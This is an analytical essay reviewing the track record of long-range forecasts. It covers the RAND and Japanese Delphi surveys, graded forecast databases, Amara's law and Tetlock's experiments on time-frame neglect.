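Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy cites the weather item as a forecast too vague to score, but Gordon counts it as a success.

The population panel's forecasts are easier to check. It expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion, so it foresaw only about two-thirds of the growth. It also thought the world might have about 8 billion people by 2100, a figure reached in 2022.

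The space panel agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable of the space programme. Their summary of the panels' forecasts included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. None of this happened. Dates like these depend heavily on how much governments spend. The weapons panel gave separate dates for normal development and for a crash programme, and thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the systems.

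Gordon later listed 13 forecasts that were "on target" and five big misses. He calls the review cursory, and he was grading his own study. His list also takes little account of dates. He counts automated translation as a success, although the 1964 report forecast that translating machines would be helping worldwide communication by 1984.

The list gives a hint that forecasts with nearer dates did better. All 13 successes come from the science panel, whose 31 items the original report printed in order of median date. Gordon counts all of the first seven as successes. Of the next twelve, which run up to a median date of 2000, he counts six as successes and three as misses, and leaves out the other three. He doesn't record how late any of the near items were.

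Other checks add little evidence about timing. Ament reviewed the forecasts in 1970, when only the nearest dates had come due. Muehlhauser includes a 2011 assessment by Parente and Anderson-Parente among the few systematic checks of long-range forecasts, but finds that all of these checks have problems such as vague wording. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the contributors to a different Delphi forecast, made in 1969. Its predictions had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

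### Japan's repeated surveys

Japan has used the Delphi method on a much larger scale. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes national surveys held about every five years since 1971. Each looks roughly thirty years ahead and has two rounds. The first five each covered 644 to 1,149 topics and drew 1,316 to 2,482 responses. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth. NISTEP's invitation to the twelfth survey (2024) announced about 836 topics, with dates up to 2055.

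Expert panels have since graded the old topics as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. By 2009, about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had been fully or partly realised. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research organisation the Institute for Future Engineering, shows that most of these were only partly realised. Its figures describe each survey's topics about twenty years after the survey.

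| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of full successes may have fallen partly because the topics became harder. Yokoo notes that the later surveys included more fundamental science and that technical problems accounted for a growing share of the failures.

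A topic could be graded "partly realised" after very little progress. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey as realised more than five years early, but the graders had marked all 13 as only partly realised. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought processes. The survey had forecast it for 2017, and the graders considered it partly realised by the end of 2009. Another was tourism around the Earth by spaceship.

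The score also depends on which topics are counted. For its first check, NISTEP assessed 530 of the 644 topics from 1971 and found that 64% had come true fully or partly. The 530 were the topics forecast to come true before 1991, plus later ones that already had. NISTEP left out later topics that had not come true, so topics with later dates could raise the score but not lower it. The successes make up about 53% of all 644 topics, but that figure is too harsh because it counts topics that were not yet due as failures.

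The newest evaluation covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, including 147 from the fifth that earlier graders had marked as unrealised. The Institute for Future Engineering carried it out for NISTEP and describes it in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023). Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then sent the unclear cases to a network of experts, and finally held expert meetings and interviews. About 70% of the topics had come true fully or partly. "Partly" was again a broad category, which included topics with an unclear definition that had come true to some extent.

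According to Yokoo, forecasts about health, life science, environment and security did well when partial successes are counted, while those about energy and transport did badly. Information and communications technology had a high share of full successes, much as computing and communications did on Kahn and Wiener's list. Some forecasts failed because something else met the same need. For example, the fifth survey included a forecast that an international network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) would cover almost every country by 2004, and the graders marked it as unrealised because an alternative technology had appeared.

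Japan's record also bears on whether failed forecasts are late or simply wrong, which Kahn and Wiener's list left open. Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics rises with time, but that the roughly 30% with no success at all does not shrink. She concludes that these topics either can't be achieved within decades or no longer serve a purpose. So a technology that has made no visible progress after twenty years seems to have a much lower chance of arriving in the next ten than it had at the start. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to give such a technology only a slightly higher chance of arriving by a far date than by a near one.

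### Early arrivals and slipping dates

Topics with early dates came true more often than topics with late ones, as in Gordon's list. But the Japanese evaluators did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say what year something was realised. These surveys therefore provide evidence of errors in both directions, but no average timing error.

About twenty years after each survey, between 20% and 30% of the topics with forecast dates still in the future had already come true, at least partly. Yokoo treats these as arriving earlier than expected, but they do not necessarily show bad forecasting. If an event has an even chance of happening before its forecast date, some events should happen years early, and fewer than half should have happened while their dates are still in the future.

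Life science is a clearer case of excessive caution. Experts in the fifth survey expected 46 of the life science topics to come true after 2010, but 29 of them, or 63%, had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. Only one or two topics in energy and in space came true early. Yokoo suspects that experts in life science and medicine assumed that hard problems take a long time. If so, they gave far dates without much thought, although the generous "partly" grade may explain some of the result.

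Other predicted dates kept getting later in successive surveys. The table shows the predicted year for preventing the spread of cancer within the body and for controlling traffic across a whole city, with the number of years from the survey in brackets. The later surveys gave two dates for cancer because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science.

| Survey | Preventing the spread of cancer | City-wide traffic control |
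|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | 1983 (12 years) |
| 1977 | 1993 (16) | 1996 (19) |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 (17 or 21) | 1997 (15) |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 (15 or 18) | 1998 (11) |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 (15 or 19) | 2003 (11) |

In 2009 the experts still expected to wait until 2023 for a drug that stops cancer from spreading, and until 2032 for its general use.

Even a run like this could occur if each advance had the same chance of arriving every year until it arrived. With even odds every 16 years, a quarter of advances would still be missing after 32 years. Among hundreds of topics, many should therefore slip for that long even if the experts' odds were right. Yokoo picked these examples because they had slipped. The traffic topic also changed, from managing the flow of cars to managing the demand for travel.

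### Agreement and accuracy

The main objection to the Delphi method is that showing people the group's answer leads them to agree but doesn't make them more likely to be right. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) reports the concern that valuable information is lost in trying to reach a representative group opinion.

When Gordon and Helmer repeated questions to the RAND panels, the middle range of answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Some of this narrowing had nothing to do with persuasion, because panel members had come and gone, and Gordon and Helmer had reworded questions and dropped some of those with the widest disagreement. They also acknowledged that feedback exerts a mild "anonymous social pressure".

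The IQ-test question shows how agreement can mislead. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test. The median answer was 1995, with a middle range of 1985 to 2025. After another round and a clarification, the median was 1990 and the range was 1984 to 2000. Programs that can answer such questions in ordinary English appeared only in the 2020s, within the earlier range but after the end of the final one.

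Cloning is a similar case from Japan. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Experts in the 1971 survey had given 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals, a much closer forecast. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which hides the answers of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

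Gordon and Helmer answer the objection by saying that a dissenter can give reasons, which the rest of the panel must consider before the next round. They admit that they did not insist on this enough. Some evidence suggests that people do more than follow the group. If everyone just moved toward the median, the median would stay where it was, but Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that it moved for about 20% of topics in Japan's tenth survey, mostly to a date two or three years later. Topics with late dates were among those that changed most. Delphi panels have often been too optimistic, so a later date was probably an improvement, though a small one compared with the delays in the cancer topic.

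The same second round narrowed the spread of answers to around five years for about half the topics. That is very precise for a survey that looks thirty years ahead. The RAND panels' middle range would have been that narrow only for developments about five years away.

*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later defence of such studies, argues that long-term forecasts are useful if they help planners separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. By that standard, the RAND study did well when its panels stayed divided. After several rounds, the science panel's middle range for extending intelligence by linking a human brain directly to a computer still ran from 1990 to "never", so planners could see that the experts did not know. They could not see this from the range for fusion power, which was 1980 to 2000.

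## Databases of graded forecasts and the doubts about them

The RAND and Japanese surveys each show how one method worked for one organisation. Other researchers have pooled forecasts from many sources to compare methods, subjects and time horizons. An early attempt, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Including the second group is generous, because the grader has to predict that those forecasts will come true.

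General technical expertise made at most a slight difference to accuracy, and expertise in the subject made none. Predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change. Forecasters were worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself.

### How a forecast gets a grade

Later studies also measured how many years each forecast was off. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast, including its method and its range, affected its accuracy. Carie Mullins, a co-author, had already extended the work for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026), the original project had 310 forecasts with known outcomes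 and the extension had 1,055. These came from 300 documents containing 2,279 forecasts, of which the analysts considered 2,092 specific enough to check. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) quotes the extension's definition of a technology forecast, which covered new technologies, changes to existing ones and technologies put to new uses.

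Open Philanthropy then paid for a third study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), limited to forecasts with ranges of ten years or more. It used 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including the RAND report and Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*. The documents cover population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology.

Analysts copied out each forecast and recorded its date, subject and method. They applied standard definitions to loose wording, so "several" meant four to ten, "soon" meant within five years, and "substantial" growth meant more than 30%. They left out statements that something "may" or "could" happen, and treated "likely" and "should" as plain predictions. Researchers then looked for two independent sources showing whether the event had happened and in what year, and a senior analyst checked the result. They established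 the outcome of 435 of the 761 usable forecasts, relying on a single authoritative source for about 15% of them.

A forecast succeeded if the event happened within a margin on either side of the predicted date. The margin was 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A thirty-year forecast had a margin of nine years. A forecast failed if the event happened outside the margin or had not happened at all.

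The timing error is the year the event happened minus the predicted year. If someone predicted a technology for 1990 and it arrived in 1987, the error is −3, which means the forecaster was too cautious. An event that never happened has no timing error.

### Accuracy at short and long range

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that Fye and colleagues found success rates of about 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for those eleven or more years ahead. The long-range forecasts did worse even though they had wider margins. The 2012 extension also found short-range forecasts more accurate than medium- and long-range ones.

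The 2018 study found no further fall between ten years and more than twenty.

| Range | Forecasts with known outcomes | Successful | Margin on either side | Chance that a random guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 3 years | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 3.3 to 6 years | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% | 6.3 years or more | 23–38% |

The last column comes from Mullins's calculations for ranges of up to 36 years. Mullins assumed that the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, so a guess is more likely to be right when the margin is wider. At ten years, the forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing. A thirty-year forecast with a 36% chance of success would barely beat a guess, which has a 32% chance.

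Accuracy therefore fell with range even though the success rate held steady. If the long-range forecasts had been allowed a margin of only three years on either side, almost certainly fewer than 36% would have succeeded. However, among events that did happen, Mullins found no tendency for the error in years to grow with range. If so, the wider margins should have raised the success rate noticeably, unless a larger share of the distant events never happened.

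It is harder to explain why long-range forecasts succeeded 14% of the time in Fye and colleagues' study and about 35% of the time in Mullins's 2018 study. The 2018 study's broader subject matter doesn't explain the difference, since its technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. The choice of documents may explain it. Open Philanthropy selected the documents for the 2018 study partly for analytical rigour. In addition, 60% of the forecasts Mullins graded had ranges over twenty years, while Fye and colleagues removed such forecasts as outliers.

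Accuracy seems to fall as forecasts look further ahead, but the size of the drop varies between studies. Under the 30% rule, accuracy in the first study is about 24 points lower for forecasts of more than ten years than for those of up to ten years, while in the third study it is the same at ten years as at more than twenty.

### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened, while quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, gave the most accurate dates.

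The 2018 study supports only the second half of this. Excluding extreme errors, the predicted event had happened in 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) and 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends (67%). On timing, 49% of the trend forecasts succeeded, compared with 17% of the expert forecasts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, so the comparison reflects the quality of that report more than the ability of experts in general. Gordon himself had graded the report much more favourably.

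Both studies also found that dates were too late about as often as they were too early, but in the 2018 study this applies only to events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts in its statistical analysis, 236 had a timing error. Most of the other 187 were presumably about events that had not happened, so their dates were too early by some unknown amount. If the 236 were split evenly between early and late, and all 187 were too early, about 72% of the 423 were too early. The true share is somewhat lower, because the 187 also include failed predictions that an existing situation would continue, for which the analysts recorded no year. Mullins took the method from the earlier studies, so the same correction probably applies to the finding by Fye and colleagues.

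Someone who gives a single date twenty years away should therefore leave a good deal of probability for "much later" or "never". Even a person who thinks the technology will probably arrive can reasonably put the chance that it arrives by a distant date well below 100%.

### Military technology forecast for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, give a more favourable picture of long-range forecasting. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, the findings of an Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. A few of the Army project's forecasts were for 2025. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and removed qualifications, so a statement that a technology might be available with sufficient progress became a statement that it would be.

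Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in the fields they knew, and each statement received at least four grades. Grades ranged from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually went with the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average grade for all 81 statements was 0.76.

That number measures how much of what the forecasts described existed by the deadline. A technology counted if someone, anywhere in the world, had built a complete system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. Armies did not need to have adopted it widely. Arriving early did not lower the score either. If a 1996 forecast predicted a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2001, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full credit, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure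 because its date was nineteen years too late. Kott and Perconti point out that 0.76 is far above the 14% in the earlier study, but the different rules could account for much of the gap.

Some of the statements were also easy, such as the one that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. By an even more generous measure from Kott and Perconti, 89% of the statements pointed to an area with significant progress and active research. That measure doesn't require a working technology, so a statement about fusion power could have passed for decades without any fusion power station being built.

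The difference between types of technology is more informative. The 38 statements about sensing, command systems and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Thirty-six statements in the first group and 30 in the second received at least half credit, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). The difference is smaller when only statements with more than half credit are counted, but it is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.035).

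Two pairs of conflicting statements from different authors slightly lowered the physical group's average, since at least one statement in each pair had to be wrong. For example, one author predicted that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, and another predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. Assuming one statement in each pair was correct, leaving out all four would raise the average only to about 0.67, so most of the gap would remain.

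### Testing Amara's law

People often explain errors in technology forecasts with Amara's law, the saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978, but Ridley reports in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that its date and context are unclear and that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. In 1965, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider quoted a similar maxim in which the short run was one year and the long run was five or ten.

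Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the two halves of the law to different mistakes. People excited about a new technology forget the mundane reasons it has little immediate impact, and they overlook how its consequences compound over time. If this is right, typical forecasts of impact are too high for near dates and too low for far ones, so they understate the difference between the two.

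The databases can test whether the law holds for arrival dates, in which case technologies should arrive later than people expect at short range and earlier than they expect at long range. Fye and colleagues found an even balance of errors, but this doesn't show whether the law holds, because opposite errors at short and long range could cancel out. Mullins found no trend in timing errors as range increased, but that study covered only long-range forecasts, of ten years or more. Many of the predicted events had not happened, which suggests that people were too optimistic at long range as well. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were also wrong mainly because they were too optimistic, though Japan's life scientists gave many dates that were too late.

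But Amara was talking about effects, and a technology can arrive ten years late and still change more than anyone expected. Wise found that predictions of effects were the less accurate kind, and in the 2018 study forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate of any subject (17 of 91). Neither result shows that people underestimated long-run effects, because overestimates also lower the success rate.

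Any collection of predictions will also tend to miss evidence for the second half of the law, which says that people underestimate technology in the long run. The clearest case is a technology that nobody predicted, which leaves no forecast to grade. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count such omissions. People who consider a technology impossible or unimportant also seldom publish a date for it. These databases therefore provide evidence against the long-run half of the law for the arrival of technologies that someone predicted, but they leave the law largely untested for the effects of technologies.

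### Muehlhauser's seven objections

Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study and then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. In the 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, he gave seven reasons it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts.

Vague wording is a serious problem even in studies that tried to filter it out. Mullins rejected only 8 of 769 forecasts as unusable. The rest included the RAND panel's forecast of "general immunization" by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones. Vaccines against individual diseases existed long before 1964. For 41% of the graded forecasts, the researchers needed at least moderate interpretation to decide what had happened. Standard definitions make the grading consistent, but they don't show what the forecaster meant.

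Muehlhauser also objects that the 2018 study treats every forecast as a date for the first occurrence of an event. For example, a 1972 document predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The 30% rule counts this forecast as a success because it was only five years off over a 28-year range, but the forecast overstated the increase by about a quarter. Mullins excluded twelve forecasts with extreme timing errors, and in five of them the event had supposedly happened before the forecast was made. These are probably misreadings. Such cases make the average timing errors unreliable, especially for the RAND forecasts.

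Missing records could change the success rates a great deal. Mullins could not establish the outcome of 43% of the usable forecasts. The overall success rate of 35% would fall to 20% if all of those forecasts had failed and rise to 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but events that happened probably leave more evidence than events that didn't, so the true figure may well be below 35%. The same problem affects comparisons between time ranges if old forecasts are harder to check.

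The objection about unstated confidence is entirely valid. The 2018 study counts 60% and 95% forecasts alike as predictions that the event will happen, so its success rates can't measure calibration. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, including a defence analyst's long discussions of uncertainty. None of these studies can therefore show whether long-range forecasters are overconfident.

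A success rate also means little without a baseline, such as the rate that a simple poll or a continued trend would have achieved. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used for comparison. Mullins's calculation makes guessing look too successful because it assumes every event will happen within 59 years, although many of the real ones did not. If only 56% of events happen, which is the share with a known date in the statistical analysis, the chance of a lucky guess falls from 12% to about 7% at ten years and from 32% to about 18% at thirty. The forecasts then compare better with guessing at every range, but their advantage still shrinks for more distant dates.

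Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test can't show this. The test's starting assumption is that a method is at least as good as guessing, so it can only provide evidence that the method is worse. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time and guesses 21%, which wasn't enough evidence to conclude that the expert forecasts were worse.

One small study has a more natural baseline. In 1981, forecasters divided 18 scenarios for mental health care into nine they expected to happen within thirty years and nine they did not. Kott and Perconti describe a 2011 check, which found that the forecasters had classified 13 correctly. Tossing a coin for each scenario would get nine right on average, and 13 or more only about 5% of the time.

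Weak incentives limit what the results show about forecasting at its best, though they don't make the recorded successes and failures wrong. Many of the forecasters had no reason to expect anyone to check their work. The novelist's main aim was to write a good story, and agencies may have wanted to attract money for the programmes they described. People with more reason to be accurate might have done better, perhaps especially at long range, where nobody expects to be held to a date.

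No study assigned methods or ranges at random, so the causes of the differences in accuracy are hard to identify. In the 2018 study, the quantitative forecasts came from three documents, and half of the successful ones came from a space agency report with a 68% success rate. Their advantage over expert forecasts could reflect the subjects or the authors as much as the method. Similarly, Fye and colleagues found a higher success rate at short range, but people may give near dates mainly to technologies that are almost ready. Mullins also tried to predict accuracy from combinations of up to four features, but no model met the very demanding standard of explaining about 80% of the variation. A feature could therefore affect accuracy without meeting that standard.

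Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about other fields, and this result holds up better than the other findings. It appears in Albright's graded forecasts, the study by Fye and colleagues, that study's 2012 extension and the military forecasts for 2020, although different people graded them under different rules. No one has shown why information technology forecasts did better, but either explanation for Albright's result, steady trends or safer forecasts, could also apply to the other three.

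Muehlhauser's last objection is that past exercises may have little in common with the forecasts a reader cares about. He was thinking of predictions about research grants, which staff at his organisation wrote quickly and often worded loosely. A commenter on his article replied that whether long-range forecasting is feasible is too general a question, and that calibrated forecasters could test themselves on the kinds of question that matter to them. That would show which subjects are predictable, but the answers would take ten years or more. Near and far forecasts in these databases are also hard to compare because they mostly come from different people. Muehlhauser considers Tetlock's tournaments the closest thing to a sound test, but most questions in the largest one had ranges of one to six months.

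## Forecasters asked about three months and six months

The largest of Tetlock's tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid five university groups to forecast political, economic and military events. The groups could use any method, and the group with the best Brier scores won, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* reports that thousands of people made over a million forecasts.

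The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, which collected forecasts from volunteers. Each year it grouped roughly the top 2% of them, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. With so many volunteers, Mellers could also run experiments, including a direct test of time-frame neglect.

### The Assad experiment

Mellers asked one randomly chosen group how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and another how likely it was to fall within six. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted the result. He knew of research in which people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and he expected forecasters to ignore the length of a period in the same way. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner made the results well known in *Superforecasting* (2015).

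| | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month answer at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The superforecasters' estimates came close to the yardstick, but the ordinary forecasters gave almost the same probability for six months as for three. Taken literally, the ordinary forecasters' figures imply that a regime that survived the first three months had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three, compared with about 11% under the superforecasters' figures.

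Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Disagreement among forecasters can make a group's figures look flatter, but it can't plausibly explain a rise of only one point. If the risk stays constant over time, a person who gives a probability *p* for three months should add *p*(1 − *p*) for six. That is 24 points for someone at 40%, and one point for someone at 1% or 99%. If the published figures are averages, consistent people could have produced a one-point rise only if nearly all of them were almost certain one way or the other. Disagreement could more easily explain the superforecasters' small shortfall. Individual answers with a standard deviation of about 19 points around the 15% average would account for all of it.

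We can't tell from two nearly equal answers which one is wrong. An answer of 41% for six months would fit well with 23% for three, so the ordinary forecasters may have judged the longer period reasonably and badly overstated the chance for the shorter one. The regime lasted until December 2024, and both of their answers were too high. Forecasters can therefore neglect the time frame without underestimating the chance of an event by the later date.

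The academic account is Mellers and colleagues (2015), *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*. The Assad question, where forecasters almost entirely neglected the length of the period, is an unusually extreme example. On the other questions that tested the same thing, ordinary forecasters raised their answers for longer periods, though by less than they should have. Forecasters in general therefore seem to adjust for the length of the period, but too little.

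Random assignment makes the comparison between three and six months sound, but it doesn't explain why superforecasters did better. Mellers and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' overall accuracy to cognitive ability and style, forecasting-specific skills, motivation, and the stimulating environment of their teams. Superforecasters differed from the other volunteers in all four, and any of these might lead someone to pay attention to a question's time period.

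### Why people overlook the time frame

Kahneman's explanation is that people unknowingly replace a hard question with an easier one. In the seminar *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) illustrated this by comparing the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska. People asked which of them is the better forecaster are tempted to answer which is more eminent, although nobody has scored Friedman's forecasts and Flack is a superforecaster.

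In the Assad case, the easier question is how strong the arguments for the regime's fall are. Soldiers were deserting and the fighting had reached the capital, but the regime had well-armed supporters and powerful allies. A person who weighs these against each other may arrive at about 40% without considering the time frame.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest a similar process for longer ranges. People first form an impression, not tied to any length of time, of how prone a government is to do something, such as build a bomb. They turn this impression into a probability for the first date, which then keeps their answers for later dates low. This last effect, called anchoring, may have affected the people who gave answers for 5, 10 and 25 years together. It can't explain the Assad result, because each person was asked about only one period.

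Another possible cause is that long stretches of future time feel shorter than they are. In *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, Gal Zauberman and colleagues (2009) had people mark on a line how long various delays felt. The lengths people marked grew much more slowly than the delays themselves. The researchers wanted to explain why people are so impatient about money they could have soon, and did not ask about the probability of events.

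If distorted time perception alone explained the ordinary forecasters' answers about Assad, six months would have to feel only about 3% longer than three, which is hard to believe. For the superforecasters, six months would have to feel about 1.7 times as long as three, which is quite plausible. Distorted time perception could therefore explain a mild shortfall, but the ordinary forecasters' answers look more like substitution.

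Experiments support parts of both explanations. Mellers showed that the length of the period had too little effect on the answers, and Zauberman and colleagues showed that future delays feel compressed. Neither experiment tested whether people were answering an easier question about the strength of the case. That explanation is inferred from the pattern of answers and from Kahneman's work on other kinds of judgement. To test it directly, researchers could ask one group to rate the strength of the case, with no dates, and see whether the ratings predict other people's probabilities equally well for short and long periods.

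### Tetlock's experts after five years and after twenty-five

Even a forecaster who pays full attention to a distant date may be unable to predict much about it. Tetlock had studied this before the IARPA tournament, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists questions such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay the same over the next five years, and whether defence spending would take a larger share of its budget over the next ten. The specialists struggled to predict better than people from other fields, and accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead.

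*Superforecasting* later described the experts' accuracy as declining toward chance five years out. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found a smaller drop than that description had led him to expect. "Long-term" in the 2005 results mostly meant three to five years, compared with one or two for "short-term". Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, and no 25-year ones had. Tetlock and colleagues now say the project did not show that forecasting is futile beyond three or five years, because it had no data directly on that question.

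The forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear weapons and borders came due by 2022. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those from a rule that always gives a 0% chance of change. The last two columns show discrimination scores from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to critics. Discrimination is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect sorting scores 1.

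| | Brier score, 5 years | Brier score, 25 years | "No change" rule, 5 and 25 years | Discrimination, 5 years | Discrimination, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 and 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 and 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.10 and 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Brier scores got worse with range in every group, partly because more had changed by the later date. When almost nothing changes, as with nuclear weapons in the first five years, anyone who predicts no change gets an excellent score. Specialists on nuclear weapons only matched that prediction at five years, but at 25 years their error was less than half as large. Their ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones barely declined. On questions about borders, that ability declined much more, and specialists did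 no better than anyone else.

The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and the five-year score depends on Pakistan alone. On average, the specialists gave these three countries a 71–75% chance of doing so within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave them 51–54%. The specialists also gave Iran 52%. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all acquired nuclear weapons. Everyone's scores became much worse, but the specialists still scored better than the others.

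The same figures allow a check on whether the far answers were too low. Averaging over all the forecasters gives roughly the following:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, average forecast | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| Nuclear status, share that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Borders, average forecast | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| Borders, share that changed | 10% | 13% | 23% |

A constant hazard would have raised the 6% to about 27% after 25 years and the 7% to about 30%. The forecasters' answers rose less than that, which brought them closer to what happened. The share of borders that changed also rose slowly, from 10% after five years to 23% after 25, when a constant hazard would have raised it to 41%.

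One likely reason is that the cases differed in risk. The most unstable borders tend to change first, leaving the safer ones. Tetlock and colleagues reject a changing hazard as an explanation for the compressed answers in this period, but these totals make their rejection harder to accept, at least for the whole set of cases. An individual forecaster may still have adjusted too little for a particular country.

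### Nuclear war within a century

In 1997 the researchers also asked 34 people how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The 50-year and 100-year dates are still ahead, but we can compare the answers with the yardstick.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Constant hazard from 5% | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
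| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant hazard from 13% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The specialists' average follows the yardstick closely. The others' average started much higher and ended in almost the same place, which looks like neglect. But the others also disagreed far more about the first ten years, with a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 5 for the specialists.

Suppose a fifth of the non-specialists had said 47% and the rest 4.5%, which roughly matches their actual average and spread. If each had then applied a constant hazard, the group would have averaged 25%, 36% and 49% for the three later dates. Disagreement among the non-specialists could therefore explain much of the gap between their average and the yardstick, especially at 50 and 100 years.

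Specialists and non-specialists gave similar answers for 2097 but had different views of the near future. Anyone who asked them only about 2097 would have concluded that they agreed.

### Why distant questions can look easy

Forecasting websites have far more data than Tetlock's early studies, though mostly at shorter ranges. On PredictionBook, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 for forecasts made less than a year before the answer and 0.140 for those made more than five years before. This difference doesn't show that people predict more accurately five years ahead than one year ahead.

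Questions with different dates can also differ in difficulty. Someone might give a 3% chance that Britain will leave NATO within ten years and a 60% chance that a party will win a close election next month. If Britain stays and the party wins, the first forecast scores 0.0009 and the second scores 0.16. The ten-year forecast gets the better (lower) score only because its question was easier.

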